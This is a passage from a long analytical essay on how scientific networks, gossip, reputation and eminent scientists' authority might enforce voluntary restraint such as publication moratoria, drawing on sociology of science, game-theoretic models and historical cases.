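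Crane's book *Invisible Colleges* (1972) added a field of mathematics, the theory of finite groups. Quality Research International gives its samples as 102 mathematicians and 221 rural sociologists. In the book's theory of growth, active researchers recruit newcomers by personal contact, so a field should grow slowly while it has few recruiters, then fast, then slowly again as it runs out of people to recruit or problems to solve. Its size should follow an S-shaped logistic curve, with a growth rate proportional to N(1 − N/K), where N is the present size and K the ceiling. The sociologist Warren Hagstrom objected in a review that straight lines or exponential curves fitted most of her graphs just as well. Chubin's *Beyond Invisible Colleges* (1985) reports the further criticism that the shape of such a curve depends on which papers the analyst counts. The curves are therefore poor evidence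 that personal ties drove the growth.

Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer (1969), in *La diffusion des innovations scientifiques*, examined 25 years of publications in one area of sociology and found that about a third of the innovations appeared when only 5 percent of the eventual authors had published. An agreement to withhold results would need to be made at that stage, when few people hold the knowledge. But those few may hardly know one another yet, because the network forms through the work.

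An invisible college can dissolve quickly. Valente and Rogers (1995) followed the rural sociologists from their beginnings at Iowa State University. By the late 1960s, just as Crane was describing their network, the sociologists were losing interest in how to get farmers to adopt new methods. American farms were producing too much, so there was little support for the research, and most of the interesting questions seemed to have been answered.

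### How the phage group became dense and then outgrew itself

Crane's questionnaires recorded a network at one moment, while the phage group shows how one formed. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria, and in the early 1940s a few scientists thought they were the simplest things in which to study what genes are. The group's central members were Max Delbrück, a German physicist turned biologist, the Italian Salvador Luria and the American Alfred Hershey. Delbrück joked that they were two enemy aliens and a misfit, according to *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, a memoir in the National Academies' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993).

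At first most phage researchers used phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves. If one laboratory's virus burst its host in 20 minutes and another's took 40, nobody could tell whether the difference lay in the viruses, the bacteria or the experimenters. In 1944 Delbrück negotiated what the group called the phage treaty, under which members would concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, that all infect the same bacterial strain, *Escherichia coli* B. Laboratories could then check their measurements against each other's, which gave their members a reason to write to each other.

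The next year Delbrück started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor on Long Island. Applicants had to pass a test that included multiplying and dividing large numbers. The course ran for 26 years and taught more than 400 students, among them Leo Szilard in 1947. Of about 130 who took the first ten courses, at least 30 became recognized phage workers or bacterial geneticists. They learned the same techniques at the same place, and many went back in later summers to do research. A newcomer could therefore meet people in one summer whom it might otherwise have taken years of conferences to meet.

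Delbrück's laboratory became a second center after he moved to the California Institute of Technology. The Pasteur Institute in Paris became a third as its members and the Americans exchanged long visits. *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* lists the group and Max Perutz's unit in Cambridge among the centers of an international network that formed soon after the war.

Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, turned this history into a model. He tracked serious discussion of current research, joint papers, the training of students and work in the same laboratory. In Quality Research International's account of the model, a few people first come to see a problem the same way, perhaps without knowing one another. They then begin to communicate in pairs and threes. If the work succeeds, clusters form around leading figures at one or a few institutions,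 and members start to think of themselves as a group. In the last stage, which most groups never reach, the students get posts elsewhere, the field develops regular ways of training and recruiting, and the community spirit fades.

Attendance at the phage group's meetings suggests that its density fell as it grew. Eight people came to the first meeting in 1947, and most of the 28 possible ties among them probably existed. The later annual meetings at Cold Spring Harbor drew hundreds. Among 300 people there are 44,850 possible ties, and if each person keeps up with 20 others, the density is under 7 percent. Density can fall this way even if nobody keeps up with fewer colleagues, because the number of possible ties grows roughly with the square of the membership, while the number of colleagues one person can know well hardly grows at all.

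A core group can survive as its field grows, but it won't necessarily stay small. In sociology, the group of researchers linked by several independent chains of coauthorship grew steadily from the early 1960s to the late 1990s. Such a core may spread ideas efficiently, but a few friends can no longer commit its members to anything by exchanging letters.

The phage treaty is the nearest thing in these studies to an agreement among members of an invisible college to limit what they did. Molecular biologists, some of whose leaders came from this group, later agreed to the recombinant DNA moratorium, but the incentives in the two cases were different. The treaty more or less enforced itself, because a researcher who went on using a private strain got results that nobody else could compare with their own. When scientists agree to stop a dangerous experiment, anyone who carries on may get the discovery.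 The phage group's history therefore shows that a dense network can agree on a standard, but not whether its members would have given up something valuable because Delbrück asked them to.

### How to find a core, and what each method misses

Researchers today look for cores in four main ways, which would work differently on the fission episode of 1939. The easiest is counting joint papers. The fission papers of that year connect Frédéric Joliot with Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, and Szilard with Walter Zinn, but not Victor Weisskopf with his close friend Halban. In fields where papers have hundreds of authors, the method can instead overstate ties, since two people on the same paper may never have spoken.

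Co-citation analysis treats two works as related when later papers cite both. It would link Fermi's and Joliot's groups, because everyone who wrote about neutrons from fission had to cite both. But it can't distinguish friends from rivals who avoid each other. Price noted that some authors prefer to cite their friends or the powerful.

Surveys that ask scientists whom they talk to depend on what the scientists remember and admit. Crane acknowledged that respondents might forget contacts or favor the prestigious ones. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, adds that the contacts people forget may be the important ones. He draws on the sociologist Mark Granovetter's argument that weak ties carry ideas between groups, because strong ties mostly lead back to people who already know each other. A survey that collects each person's closest contacts will therefore make a field look more self-contained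 than it is. In a study of restraint, such a survey would record the close contacts, who have something to withdraw from a colleague who breaks ranks, but may miss the weak ties along which a leak is likely to travel.

Interviews and letters give the most detail but cover few people. Collins interviewed physicists in laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, which a Canadian defense laboratory had kept classified for two years before announcing it in 1970. Someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days, but nobody Collins interviewed had got one working from written sources alone. Part of the skill passed only through visits, calls and exchanges of staff, and physicists could not always have put it into words. Maps drawn from publications show who has read about a technique but not who can perform it, and an agreement to hold the technique back depends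 on the people who can perform it. Collins's result also suggests a kind of restraint that Szilard did not consider, in which scientists publish but decline to help others repeat the work.

All four methods require someone to decide first who belongs to the field. Crane's 147 scientists have 10,731 possible ties among them, but only 1,326 if the transients and defectors are excluded, so the density calculated from the same evidence could differ several-fold. Chubin warns that membership may exist only in the observer's definition. He prefers the term "research circles" for groups that have no clear edges, often overlap and may be past their peak by the time a sociologist studies them.

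Zuccala (2006), in *Modeling the invisible college*, argued that an invisible college is both a structure, which can be identified from publications, and a social process, which has to be observed. Some researchers had treated it as only one or the other. She defined it as a set of interacting scholars who share a specialty, often publish on it and communicate formally and informally toward common goals, even when they work far apart. She proposed studying the specialty, the scientists as social actors, and the setting in which they find and use information together. This is a better guide to what to study, but the definition does not require members to have any power over one another's actions.

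### From talking to restraining

The most damaging criticism of the social explanation of restraint comes from Lee Harvey, who writes Quality Research International's glossary. Harvey grants that Price and Crane showed that scientists form communicating groups and that this helps knowledge grow. But he thinks the approach ignores how a group's norms are enforced or become effective. Crane held that invisible colleges set norms for research, social dealings, citation and the use of information. Chubin favored a nearly opposite definition, in which a circle has no formal leadership and no instituted norms. Communication data cannot show which view is right, because a questionnaire about who discusses work with whom will get the same answers in a group that punishes its members and in one that never does.

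Harvey fairly criticizes these sociologists for leaving a question unanswered, although most of them had not set out to answer it. Answering it would require finding a breach, establishing who learned of it and following what happened to the person responsible. Studies of gossip and reputation among scientists come closer to this than maps of who talks to whom.

David (1997), in *Communication Norms and the Collective Cognitive Performance of 'Invisible Colleges'*, used economic theory to model how communication can lead to conformity among researchers who have to interpret uncertain experiments and who protect their reputations by agreeing with the colleagues around them. He used the "voter model", in which people repeatedly adopt the view of a randomly chosen contact. In a finite connected network, everyone eventually agrees. In a simple version, a view's chance of prevailing is proportional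 to the number of ties its holders have at the start. If Ada alone among the six believes that an experiment is dangerous, her view prevails with probability 4/14, or 29 percent. If Emil alone believes it, the probability is 1/14, or 7 percent.

The model makes it plausible that central figures have unusual influence, but it concerns beliefs, and people in it lose nothing by changing their minds. Szilard had difficulty in 1939 because silence required a great sacrifice. David also stresses that consensus does not make a belief true, so members of such a network could agree just as firmly that a dangerous experiment is safe.

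The memo exchange run through the Information Exchange Groups is a rare case in this literature where somebody did impose a penalty. The groups eventually attracted over 3,600 participants and produced more than 2,500 documents, according to *The Prehistory of Biology Preprints* (Cobb, 2017). By 1967 the scheme was effectively dead because journal publishers refused to accept articles that had already circulated in it. The participants exchanged many drafts and had an obvious interest in continuing, but they also needed publications, which the publishers controlled.

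## How gossip and reputation enforce unwritten rules among scientists

A scientist who punishes a colleague for breaking an unwritten rule may lose a friend or a collaborator, while the benefit is shared by everyone who wanted the rule kept. Knowing who talks to whom does not explain why anyone would take that risk. Sociologists and economists have offered explanations, and a few researchers have asked scientists what happens in practice.

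### Why closure makes a norm enforceable

Coleman's argument in *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital* starts with an action that harms other people. Suppose a physicist publishes a result that two colleagues wanted to keep quiet. If the colleagues don't know each other, each has to decide alone whether to punish the physicist, and one person's displeasure may not matter much. If they do, they can agree on a joint response, or one can reward the other for acting. The reward helps make up for what the punisher loses. For example, a scientist who stops working with the offender loses a coauthor but may gain other colleagues' gratitude.

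Coleman adds that people who are connected in several ways can use obligations from one relationship in another. For example, two coauthors may also be neighbors, and one can draw on a favor owed by the other as a neighbor when making a request about a paper. He also warns that effective norms can suppress new ideas that would benefit everyone, along with harmful ones.

Krugljakov and Strobel (2012), in *Social Closure and Social Norms*, tested the argument in a three-player laboratory game of 20 rounds. Each round, everyone received 50 tokens. One player, the taker, could then gain up to 20 tokens, and each of the other two lost the same amount. Each victim could spend up to 15 tokens on punishment, and the taker lost one token for every token spent. In groups with closure, about 20 percent of the victims' chat was about coordinating, compared with 1 percent in groups without it. But takers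 took more on average in the closed groups. Victims punished little, and less as the game went on. Coleman expected people to overcome the cost of punishing by encouraging each other to continue, but the victims did not do this.

The players shared no friendships or careers outside the laboratory, so the experiment left out most of what members of an invisible college can withhold from one another. Still, it suggests that a chance to talk is not enough to make people enforce a norm.

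### When strangers do the punishing

In a field with hundreds of members, an offender will often meet people they have not wronged. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can still sustain cooperation if cheating one person leads to punishment by others. This can work even when members know only what has happened to them.

In the model in Pei's *Lecture 16* (2023), people pair off at random every round, without learning who their partner is, and each one cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both cheat, each gets nothing. Someone who cheats a cooperative partner gets more than 1 point, and the partner loses points. In a single round, a player always scores higher by cheating.

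Suppose everyone cooperates until someone cheats them, and cheats everyone from then on. The first cheater turns one victim into a cheater. In the next round those two people turn two more, and after ten rounds nearly two-thirds of a group of 1,000 would be cheating. The first cheater would soon meet partners who cheat in return, so someone who cares enough about the future has a reason not to start.

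However, the victims may not want to carry out their part. A person who meets a cheat in the first round knows that almost everyone else is still cooperating, and may do better by continuing to cooperate, which slows the collapse. Kandori's solution works if a person loses enough by cooperating with a cheat, but Pei notes that this loss has to be implausibly large in a big group. The economist Glenn Ellison found a better solution, in which occasional amnesties return everybody to cooperation. The collapse then does less harm, so people have less reason to delay it by tolerating cheats.

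In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of such models, Wolitzky (2022) doubts that anonymous communities can rely on this threat. If each person has even a small fixed chance of being someone who always cheats, cooperation fails once the group is large enough, however patient its members are. This is because one more cheater makes little difference to a large group that already contains some. Letting people recognize their partners does not solve the problem if any two of them rarely meet. Gossip can solve it by letting partners tell each other how everyone else has behaved, so that the community can penalize particular people.

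The difference matters especially for restraint. When the Columbia physicists published after Joliot's team did in 1939, they did roughly what Kandori's rule prescribes. This ended the secrecy but could hardly punish Joliot. A group that wants to preserve a pact after one breach needs a penalty that falls only on the offender.

### The Maghribi traders and the dispute over them

The best-known historical example of such penalties comes from the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to overseas agents, who could lie about the sale price or keep the goods. Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argued that the traders formed a "coalition" in which an agent who cheated one merchant risked losing the business of the others. The evidence is mainly letters that survived in a synagogue in Fustat,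 now part of Cairo.

One trader in these letters, Abun ben Sadaqa of Jerusalem, was accused of embezzling another Maghribi's money. According to *The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012), merchants as far away as Sicily then ended their dealings with him. Abun complained in a letter to a former associate that the man was ashamed to receive his letters, and wrote in another that nobody in those lands would go into business with him.

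Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reply that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used courts to enforce their agreements. Part of the argument about Abun is over the meaning of "court". He cursed whoever had spread a story heard in one, which Edwards and Ogilvie take to be a court of law. Greif answers that the original word, *majlis*, could mean any hall where people gathered.

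The two sides are closer than their language suggests, and mainly disagree about how much courts and reputation each mattered. Greif accepts that the traders sometimes went to court, and adds that courts helped by making cheating public. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders belonged to a network of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts. In *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), Greif found that less than 1 percent of the content of the surviving documents concerned legal activity of any kind. Edwards and Ogilvie object that these documents are a biased sample. The objection is reasonable, since nobody deposited papers in the synagogue systematically, but a biased sample also makes it hard to show that the traders used courts often.

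Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, studied more than 200 of the merchants' letters and found that the merchants formed clusters with ties between them. Bernstein argues that such a network could have supported trade among many distant merchants with little or no help from public courts. This makes Greif's account more plausible but doesn't prove it. It also suggests that a divided network, like the version in which Ada and Ben link two groups of three, can still enforce promises if the people who link the groups pass on news reliably.

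Abun's case is good evidence that people who had lost nothing sometimes punished a colleague, but it cannot show how often they did so or whether fear of punishment kept other agents honest.

### How likely discovery has to be

A simple condition shows when the loss of colleagues' goodwill should deter a breach. Let g be a researcher's one-time gain from the breach, and B the yearly value of colleagues' goodwill, which includes early drafts, invitations and references. Let q be the chance that colleagues learn of the breach, and d the weight the researcher gives to next year compared with this year.

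If colleagues find out, the researcher loses goodwill from next year onward. The value of that loss today is dB + d²B + d³B and so on, which adds up to B × d/(1 − d). The breach does not pay if

g ≤ q × B × d/(1 − d).

Wolitzky uses the same factor, d/(1 − d), for two people who deal repeatedly with each other and always notice cheating. Adding q allows for colleagues who may never hear about the cheating.

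For illustration, if g = 10, B = 2 and d = 0.9, the goodwill is worth 2 × 0.9/0.1 = 18. The breach then brings no net gain if q is at least 10/18, or about 0.56.

To see what closure contributes, suppose that colleagues can hear of the breach only from contacts they share with the offender, and that each shared contact passes on the news with probability 0.2, independently of the others. With three shared contacts, the chance that at least one passes it on is 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49, which is too low for the threat to work. With four it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.59, which is enough, so one more shared contact can decide whether the threat works.

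No two people in the original network of Ada, Ben and their colleagues share more than two contacts. In a group of six, every pair would share four contacts only if everyone knew everyone else, but pairs in a larger group can reach that number with a smaller share of the possible ties. In an invisible college of 100 people, the size Price thought typical, two members would share about four contacts on average if a fifth of the possible ties existed and were randomly distributed. Among 300 people who each keep up with 20 others, the average would be only about 1.3. Real ties cluster, so colleagues within a subgroup would share more contacts than this and colleagues in different subgroups fewer.

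Assuming that contacts act independently probably makes closure look more effective than it is. Four people who work in the same laboratory may discuss a breach and agree to say nothing, in which case they do little more to enforce the rule than a single contact would.

### What physicists and biologists report

The most direct evidence from science comes from *Gossip as Social Control* (Vaidyanathan, Khalsa and Ecklund, 2016), which draws on interviews with 251 physicists and biologists at elite and less elite universities and research institutes in the United States, Britain and India. Many of these scientists were reluctant or unable to take formal action against behavior they considered unethical, so they warned colleagues informally. Many were confident that these warnings worked by damaging the offender's reputation. But the researchers concluded that gossip had limited effect, particularly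 when the offender had higher status than the people gossiping.

In AHRECS's *Dealing with “normal” misbehavior in science*, Vaidyanathan describes misbehavior such as sloppy research, exploiting students and delaying a review of a rival's paper to publish first. Gossip among senior scientists could keep a postdoctoral researcher or junior lecturer from getting a job or promotion. But people who trusted gossip also described stars who published in leading journals because they cut corners, or who were prolific because they exploited students. Overall, Vaidyanathan judges gossip to be "rather ineffective" as a means of control.

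Times Higher Education's *Academic gossip network 'fails to punish senior scientists'* (2016) reports that some supervisors warned other institutions not to hire postdoctoral researchers whose work they considered "dodgy". At an Indian university, former students put up posters warning that a biology professor abused students, but new students kept coming. Some suspected that the posters were a trick to keep competitors away.

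The compliance condition helps explain this difference. A junior researcher needs references and a permanent job, so a few senior colleagues control much of the value of B. A famous professor may lose the respect of former students and some peers but keep grants, journal space and new recruits, so news of the professor's conduct can spread widely without causing much loss.

The interviews are better evidence of what scientists believe and do than of how well gossip deters people. The researchers did not compare the careers of similar offenders with and without bad reputations, and nobody can count the offenses that fear of gossip prevented. They also mostly studied behavior that scientists openly condemn. By contrast, colleagues may disagree about whether publishing a dangerous but important result is wrong, and some may admire the person who does it.

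Experiments give more support to the idea that gossip deters rule-breaking. Grayson, Feinberg and colleagues write in *Ironic effects of prosocial gossip in driving inaccurate social perceptions* that gossip makes people more cooperative in economic games but can also leave them with a less accurate view of one another. Zócalo Public Square's *The Social Upside of Workplace Gossip* describes research in which people worried about their reputations and so followed group norms more closely when other members had a strong tendency to gossip.

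Wolitzky describes a study in Kampala, Uganda, that helps separate fear of punishment from affection. James Habyarimana and colleagues asked people to divide money with someone else. When the recipient could not see who was giving, people were no more generous to members of their own ethnic group than to others. When the recipient could identify the giver, people became substantially more generous to their own group. This suggests they expected their own group to be better able to hold them to account.

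These experiments show that a threat to reputation can change behavior, but the stakes are small sums of money or minor favors. A researcher with a major discovery has far more to gain from breaking a rule, and the studies cannot show how much gossip would outweigh that gain.

### When the threat is too weak

Small changes to the worked example can make even certain discovery an insufficient deterrent.

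| Case | Gain from the breach | Loss if colleagues certainly find out | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 18 | 0.56 |
| A much larger discovery | 20 | 18 | No chance is high enough |
| Half the goodwill is replaceable elsewhere | 10 | 9 | No chance is high enough |
| Only three more years of work | 10 | 4.9 | No chance is high enough |

The second case could involve a discovery that would secure a researcher's reputation for life. In the third, the researcher might move to a company, or to a country where scientists do not share the norm. The researcher would still lose former colleagues' goodwill but would need it less.

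People near the end of their careers have fewer years left to benefit from a good reputation. Family reputation partly solves this problem for diamond merchants. According to Richman's *Community Enforcement of Informal Contracts*, New York's merchants inherit good reputations from their families and pass them on, so they have reason to stay honest through their last deal. Scientists cannot pass on a reputation in quite the same way, though an elderly professor may worry that a scandal would hurt former students.

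### False stories, fear and silence

Gossip also weakens deterrence when it harms people who have kept the rules. If innocent researchers lose their colleagues' goodwill with probability f, good behavior protects them less, and q − f replaces q in the condition. With f = 0.1, the example requires five shared contacts instead of four, because four now give only 0.59 − 0.10 = 0.49.

False stories can be very damaging. One British physicist told Vaidyanathan and colleagues that a senior colleague had spread negative rumors about him, and that others then withdrew from collaborations. Greif quotes the historian Jessica Goldberg, who says that Abun ben Sadaqa eventually cleared his name of embezzlement but had little success in keeping or extending his business ties.

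More mutual contacts do not necessarily correct such mistakes. Burt linked closure to character assassination, and politeness may be one reason for the link. People often repeat stories that fit what their listener already seems to think and leave out those that do not. A scientist who hears the same complaint from four colleagues may then count it as four independent reports, even though it all came from one rival.

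Fear of retaliation keeps true stories from spreading. Some scientists interviewed worried that powerful offenders would strike back, while others did not want to be known as troublemakers. eBay had a similar problem when buyers and sellers rated each other. Wolitzky cites evidence from 2006 and 2007 that sellers often waited for a buyer's rating and answered a bad one with a bad one. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving bad ratings for buyers. Universities can protect people who report misconduct, as Vaidyanathan recommends, but this uses formal rules to make up for the weakness of informal ones.

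Colleagues may also keep a breach secret because they like the offender or because they learned of it in confidence, as happened with several scientists who knew of He Jiankui's plans to edit human embryos. How much damage this secrecy does can depend on the network's structure. Wolitzky notes that many models require a network to stay connected after the removal of any one person, so that no individual can stop news from reaching the rest. Neither version of the six-person network meets this condition. In the original version, if Ada keeps quiet about Emil, nobody else has a tie through which to find out.

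Harsher penalties can make silence more likely. Wolitzky describes work by the economists Nageeb Ali and David Miller, who studied communities that shun cheats and depend on members to report them. If the shunning is permanent, a victim may do better by hiding the offense and cheating in turn than by reporting it, whereas a community that eventually readmits offenders can give members a reason to tell the truth. Their model concerns self-interest rather than loyalty, but friendship could also make people less willing to report when penalties are harsh, since a scientist may be more willing to report a friend if the penalty is a year without invitations rather than the end of a career.

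## How the authority of leading scientists makes or breaks an agreement

Gossip rarely harms famous scientists much, and their fame gives their opinions weight with people who have never met them. They can therefore bring strangers into an agreement, and can also badly damage one they oppose.

### Where authority comes from

The sociologist Robert Merton (1968), in *The Matthew Effect in Science*, drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates. The laureates repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little when they write a paper together or make the same discovery separately. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. He found the laureates credible because they were describing a bias in their own favor. When one physicist was young, famous colleagues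 got the credit for things he had also worked out, and later he got credit for other people's ideas.

Recognized scientists gain authority partly because nobody can read everything, so readers look for cues such as a familiar name. Merton cites a finding that any one chemist read only about half a percent of the articles in chemistry journals. The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole scored how visible American physicists' work was to other physicists in the country. Nobel laureates scored 85, other members of the National Academy of Sciences 72, winners of lesser awards 38, and physicists with no awards 17.

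Eminent scientists also tend to have trained in the same places. According to Merton, 34 of 55 American Nobel laureates had worked under other laureates when they were young. Six universities awarded 22 percent of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69 percent of those earned by future laureates. Leading figures who shared teachers and laboratories may find it easier to agree in private, though they may also overlook the same things. In 1998, Zuckerman defended this stratification. According to the course text *The social structure of science*, she argued that science would work badly if it distributed resources equally or at random.

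Because of the Matthew effect, famous scientists lose less credit by withholding a discovery. Suppose a laureate and a newcomer make the same discovery, hold it back, and publish together years later. A dated manuscript can prove that the newcomer was just as early, but readers will probably remember the laureate. Eminent scientists who ask everyone to keep silent may therefore be asking others to give up more than they do themselves.

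Merton also describes a "ratchet effect", in which scientists who reach a certain eminence rarely fall far below it. He was writing about achievement rather than misconduct, but the effect suggests why an informal sanction may not deter a laureate, who would keep that title even after breaking an agreement.

### Persuading, vouching and controlling

A leading scientist can persuade colleagues that a danger is real, vouch for the good faith of people those colleagues do not know, or control the journals, money and jobs they need. One person may have only one of these powers.

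In Merton's paper, the biologist Seymour Benzer recalls that Max Delbrück, the leader of the phage group, wrote to Benzer's wife that her husband should stop writing so many papers. "And I did stop," Benzer said. Delbrück's opinion alone was enough to get a colleague to publish less. But Delbrück was worried about quality, and Benzer thought the advice had saved him, so this was a much easier request to accept than one to give up a discovery.

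Vouching helps when researchers already believe in the danger but doubt one another. Suppose Clara, in the six-person network, will hold back a result only if she thinks there is at least a 60 percent chance that all five of her colleagues will do the same. If she thinks each is 90 percent likely to comply, independently of the others, the chance is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, and she publishes. If Ada has spoken to everyone and her assurance raises Clara's estimate for each to 95 percent, the chance becomes 77 percent and Clara holds back. But if Ada instead says that Emil is as likely to publish as not, the chance falls to 0.9⁴ × 0.5, or 33 percent. A trusted person's doubt about one colleague can therefore reduce confidence in the agreement by more than her assurance about all of them would raise it.

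Control can work even on scientists who neither accept the case for restraint nor trust the people making it. An editor can delay their papers, and a funder can refuse them grants. This power usually comes with a post, so it can pass to a successor, while trust in a particular person may not. But it affects only people who need that journal or that money.

### What happens when an eminent scientist dies

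The influence of eminent scientists is hard to measure because the able people who seek them out might have done well anyway. *Superstar Extinction*, by the economists Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), got around this problem by using the sudden deaths of 112 eminent American life scientists between 1979 and 2003, all aged 67 or younger and still active in research. It followed 5,267 medical school faculty members who had written papers with these scientists, and matched nearly all of them with similar scientists whose eminent coauthor had not died.

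After the star's death, the coauthors' output fell by about 8 percent and did not recover, with each paper weighted by how often other papers cite its journal. Even without counting papers written with the star, their output fell by about 5 percent.

Coauthors of stars with ties to government funding panels did not lose detectably more than others, as they should have if the stars had mainly helped by providing access to funding and journals. Neither did the stars' former trainees. The fall was especially large, at 12.2 percent, among coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, which suggests that they had lost a source of ideas. These results are only weak evidence against gatekeeping, because about five of the 112 stars had recently sat on a funding panel and the study could not rule out that stars had influenced journal editors.

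The second study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), looked at people outside the star's circle. It used the deaths of 452 stars, including some who died after long illnesses. It sorted papers into narrow subfields by keywords and wording, so that membership did not depend on friendships or citations. It then compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 similar ones whose stars were alive.

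After a star scientist died, the number of papers by the star's collaborators fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by people who had never written with the star rose by 8.6 percent. These outsiders were mostly newcomers to the subfield rather than the star's old competitors. The number of their papers among the most cited 1 percent rose by about 38 percent.

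Few of these stars could have kept outsiders away by controlling resources, since only three had sat on a funding panel in their last five years and another three had edited a journal. The researchers suggest that the prospect of challenging a luminary was enough to deter outsiders. In support of this, outsiders' papers rose by about 13 percent after the death of a star in the more cited half of the sample, but by a statistically insignificant 4 percent after a death in the less cited half.

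The stars' collaborators may have kept some outsiders away even after the stars died. In subfields that had lost a highly cited star, outsiders' papers rose by about 14 percent where coauthors formed looser networks and 7 percent where they formed tighter ones. This would fit the idea that tight networks help a group protect its territory, but the difference could be due to chance.

The results suggest that eminent scientists influence people they have never worked with, and a moratorium has to reach such people. But the effect is far too small to keep a result secret. Even while the stars were alive, non-collaborators wrote almost nine-tenths of the papers in these subfields, not counting the stars' own. The stars had also not asked anyone to stop work. Outsiders who stayed away could write about something else, and their total output did not rise when they entered these subfields. Avoiding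 a subject that a famous rival dominates is much easier than suppressing a finished result. The researchers also do not know whether the pattern holds in company research or in fields that depend on expensive equipment.

### Averaging opinions with a leader who will not move

A simple model shows what a central figure's persuasion could achieve if people kept discussing a question. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, trace it to the psychologist John French, who wanted to measure "social power", and the statistician Morris DeGroot, who wanted a way for experts to reach a joint estimate. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and those of the people they respect:

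new opinion of person i = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + ... + wᵢₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the current opinions, and the weights each person gives add up to 1. In the voter model, by contrast, people copy one another's views whole.

Suppose the six researchers rate their support for holding back a result from 0 (publish now) to 100 (keep it secret), and each gives equal weight to their own rating and to each contact's. If everyone is willing to change their rating, they all end up with the same one, a weighted average of the starting ratings in which Ada's counts for 25 percent and Emil's for 10 percent.

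Suppose Ada starts at 100 and never changes her mind, while the others start at 0. The last column of the table shows what happens if Ben never changes his mind either.

| Researcher | After one round | After two rounds | In the end | In the end if Ben is fixed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ben | 20 | 37 | 100 | 0 |
| Clara | 33 | 51 | 100 | 50 |
| David | 33 | 51 | 100 | 50 |
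| Emil | 50 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Fay | 0 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

If only Ada's opinion is fixed, everyone ends up sharing it, even Fay, who has no direct tie to her. If two leaders hold fixed but different opinions, the group never agrees. Clara and David, who listen to both, settle halfway, while Emil and Fay each follow the only leader they know. Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010), in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, describe a related model in which the followers' opinions keep fluctuating instead of settling.

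The model exaggerates the power of stubbornness. If Emil were the only person who refused to change his mind, everyone would eventually adopt his view too, even though he has only one contact. In practice, people stop listening to a colleague who never gives way, unless they have another reason to respect them. Fame may be such a reason, so the model is more plausible for a laureate than for a student.

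### Why one dissenter may outweigh many supporters

Suppose support for secrecy runs from 0 to 100, and a follower listens equally to several supporters fixed at 100 and one dissenter fixed at 0. With s supporters, the follower ends up at 100 × s/(s + 1), which is 80 for four supporters and 90 for nine. If people keep a secret only when their support reaches 95, it takes 19 supporters to offset one dissenter.

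In the model, a dissenter has no more influence than a supporter. One dissenter still threatens restraint more than publication, because restraint needs nearly everyone's cooperation and publication needs only one willing author. Someone who dissents from restraint may also be that author. If 19 leading figures favored publishing and one favored secrecy, the follower would end up at 5 and the result would be published.

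A dissenter's actions matter as well as their opinions. In 1939 and 1940 Fermi opposed secrecy but complied when his colleagues decided on it, whereas Joliot published. An eminent critic who complies with a moratorium may do it little harm, and might even reassure others that they can comply without accepting every claim about the danger. A critic without a laboratory cannot personally break the moratorium but can encourage scientists who have laboratories to do so.

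The asymmetry would look doubtful if an agreement held for years although a respected researcher openly opposed it and had the means to break it. The asymmetry should matter less where editors or funders can stop work regardless of who supports it, and more where people can only persuade one another. That may be true of machine learning, where Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio disagree with Yann LeCun, their fellow founder of deep learning, about catastrophic risk.

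### When authority silences a warning

Leading scientists can also be wrong about a danger, and their standing then makes it harder for anyone else to warn of it. Fermi thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and he knew more about neutrons than almost anyone who might have contradicted him.

Merton warned that the Matthew effect can become an "idol of authority" that holds back knowledge. The Royal Society rejected John Waterston's classic paper on the speed of molecules as "nothing but nonsense". A committee of the British Association turned down a paper by the eminent physicist Lord Rayleigh when his name was missing from the manuscript, then found merit in it after learning he had written it. Merton admitted that almost nothing was known about how often such cases occurred. The rise in highly cited papers by outsiders after a star scientist's death is better evidence that eminence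 can discourage valuable work, though it does not show that any of this work concerned a danger.

The averaging model raises a similar worry. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) applies it to people who each start with an independent, imperfect estimate of the truth. As the group grows, everyone's opinion converges to the truth only if the most influential person's share of influence shrinks toward zero. If Ada kept her 25 percent share in a field of thousands, her mistakes would never average out.

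Experiments partly support this. Government Executive's *Groups Are Often Smarter Without ‘Opinion Leaders’* (2017) describes work by the sociologist Damon Centola in which groups became much more accurate when members revised their estimates in networks that gave everyone equal influence. Centola warned that "as soon as you have opinion leaders, social influence becomes really dangerous." But *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2020) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that whether a centralized or an equal network helps depends on participants' initial beliefs.

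The first person to notice a danger may be the only one. If a group gives every member's opinion equal weight, that person's view will have almost no effect, however well founded it is. A lone warning may therefore need a famous supporter to be heard, as when Leo Szilard turned to Albert Einstein to reach the White House.

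## How the race to be first works against withholding

A scientist who believes a warning, and trusts the colleagues who give it, may still publish for fear of losing priority.

### Why being first matters

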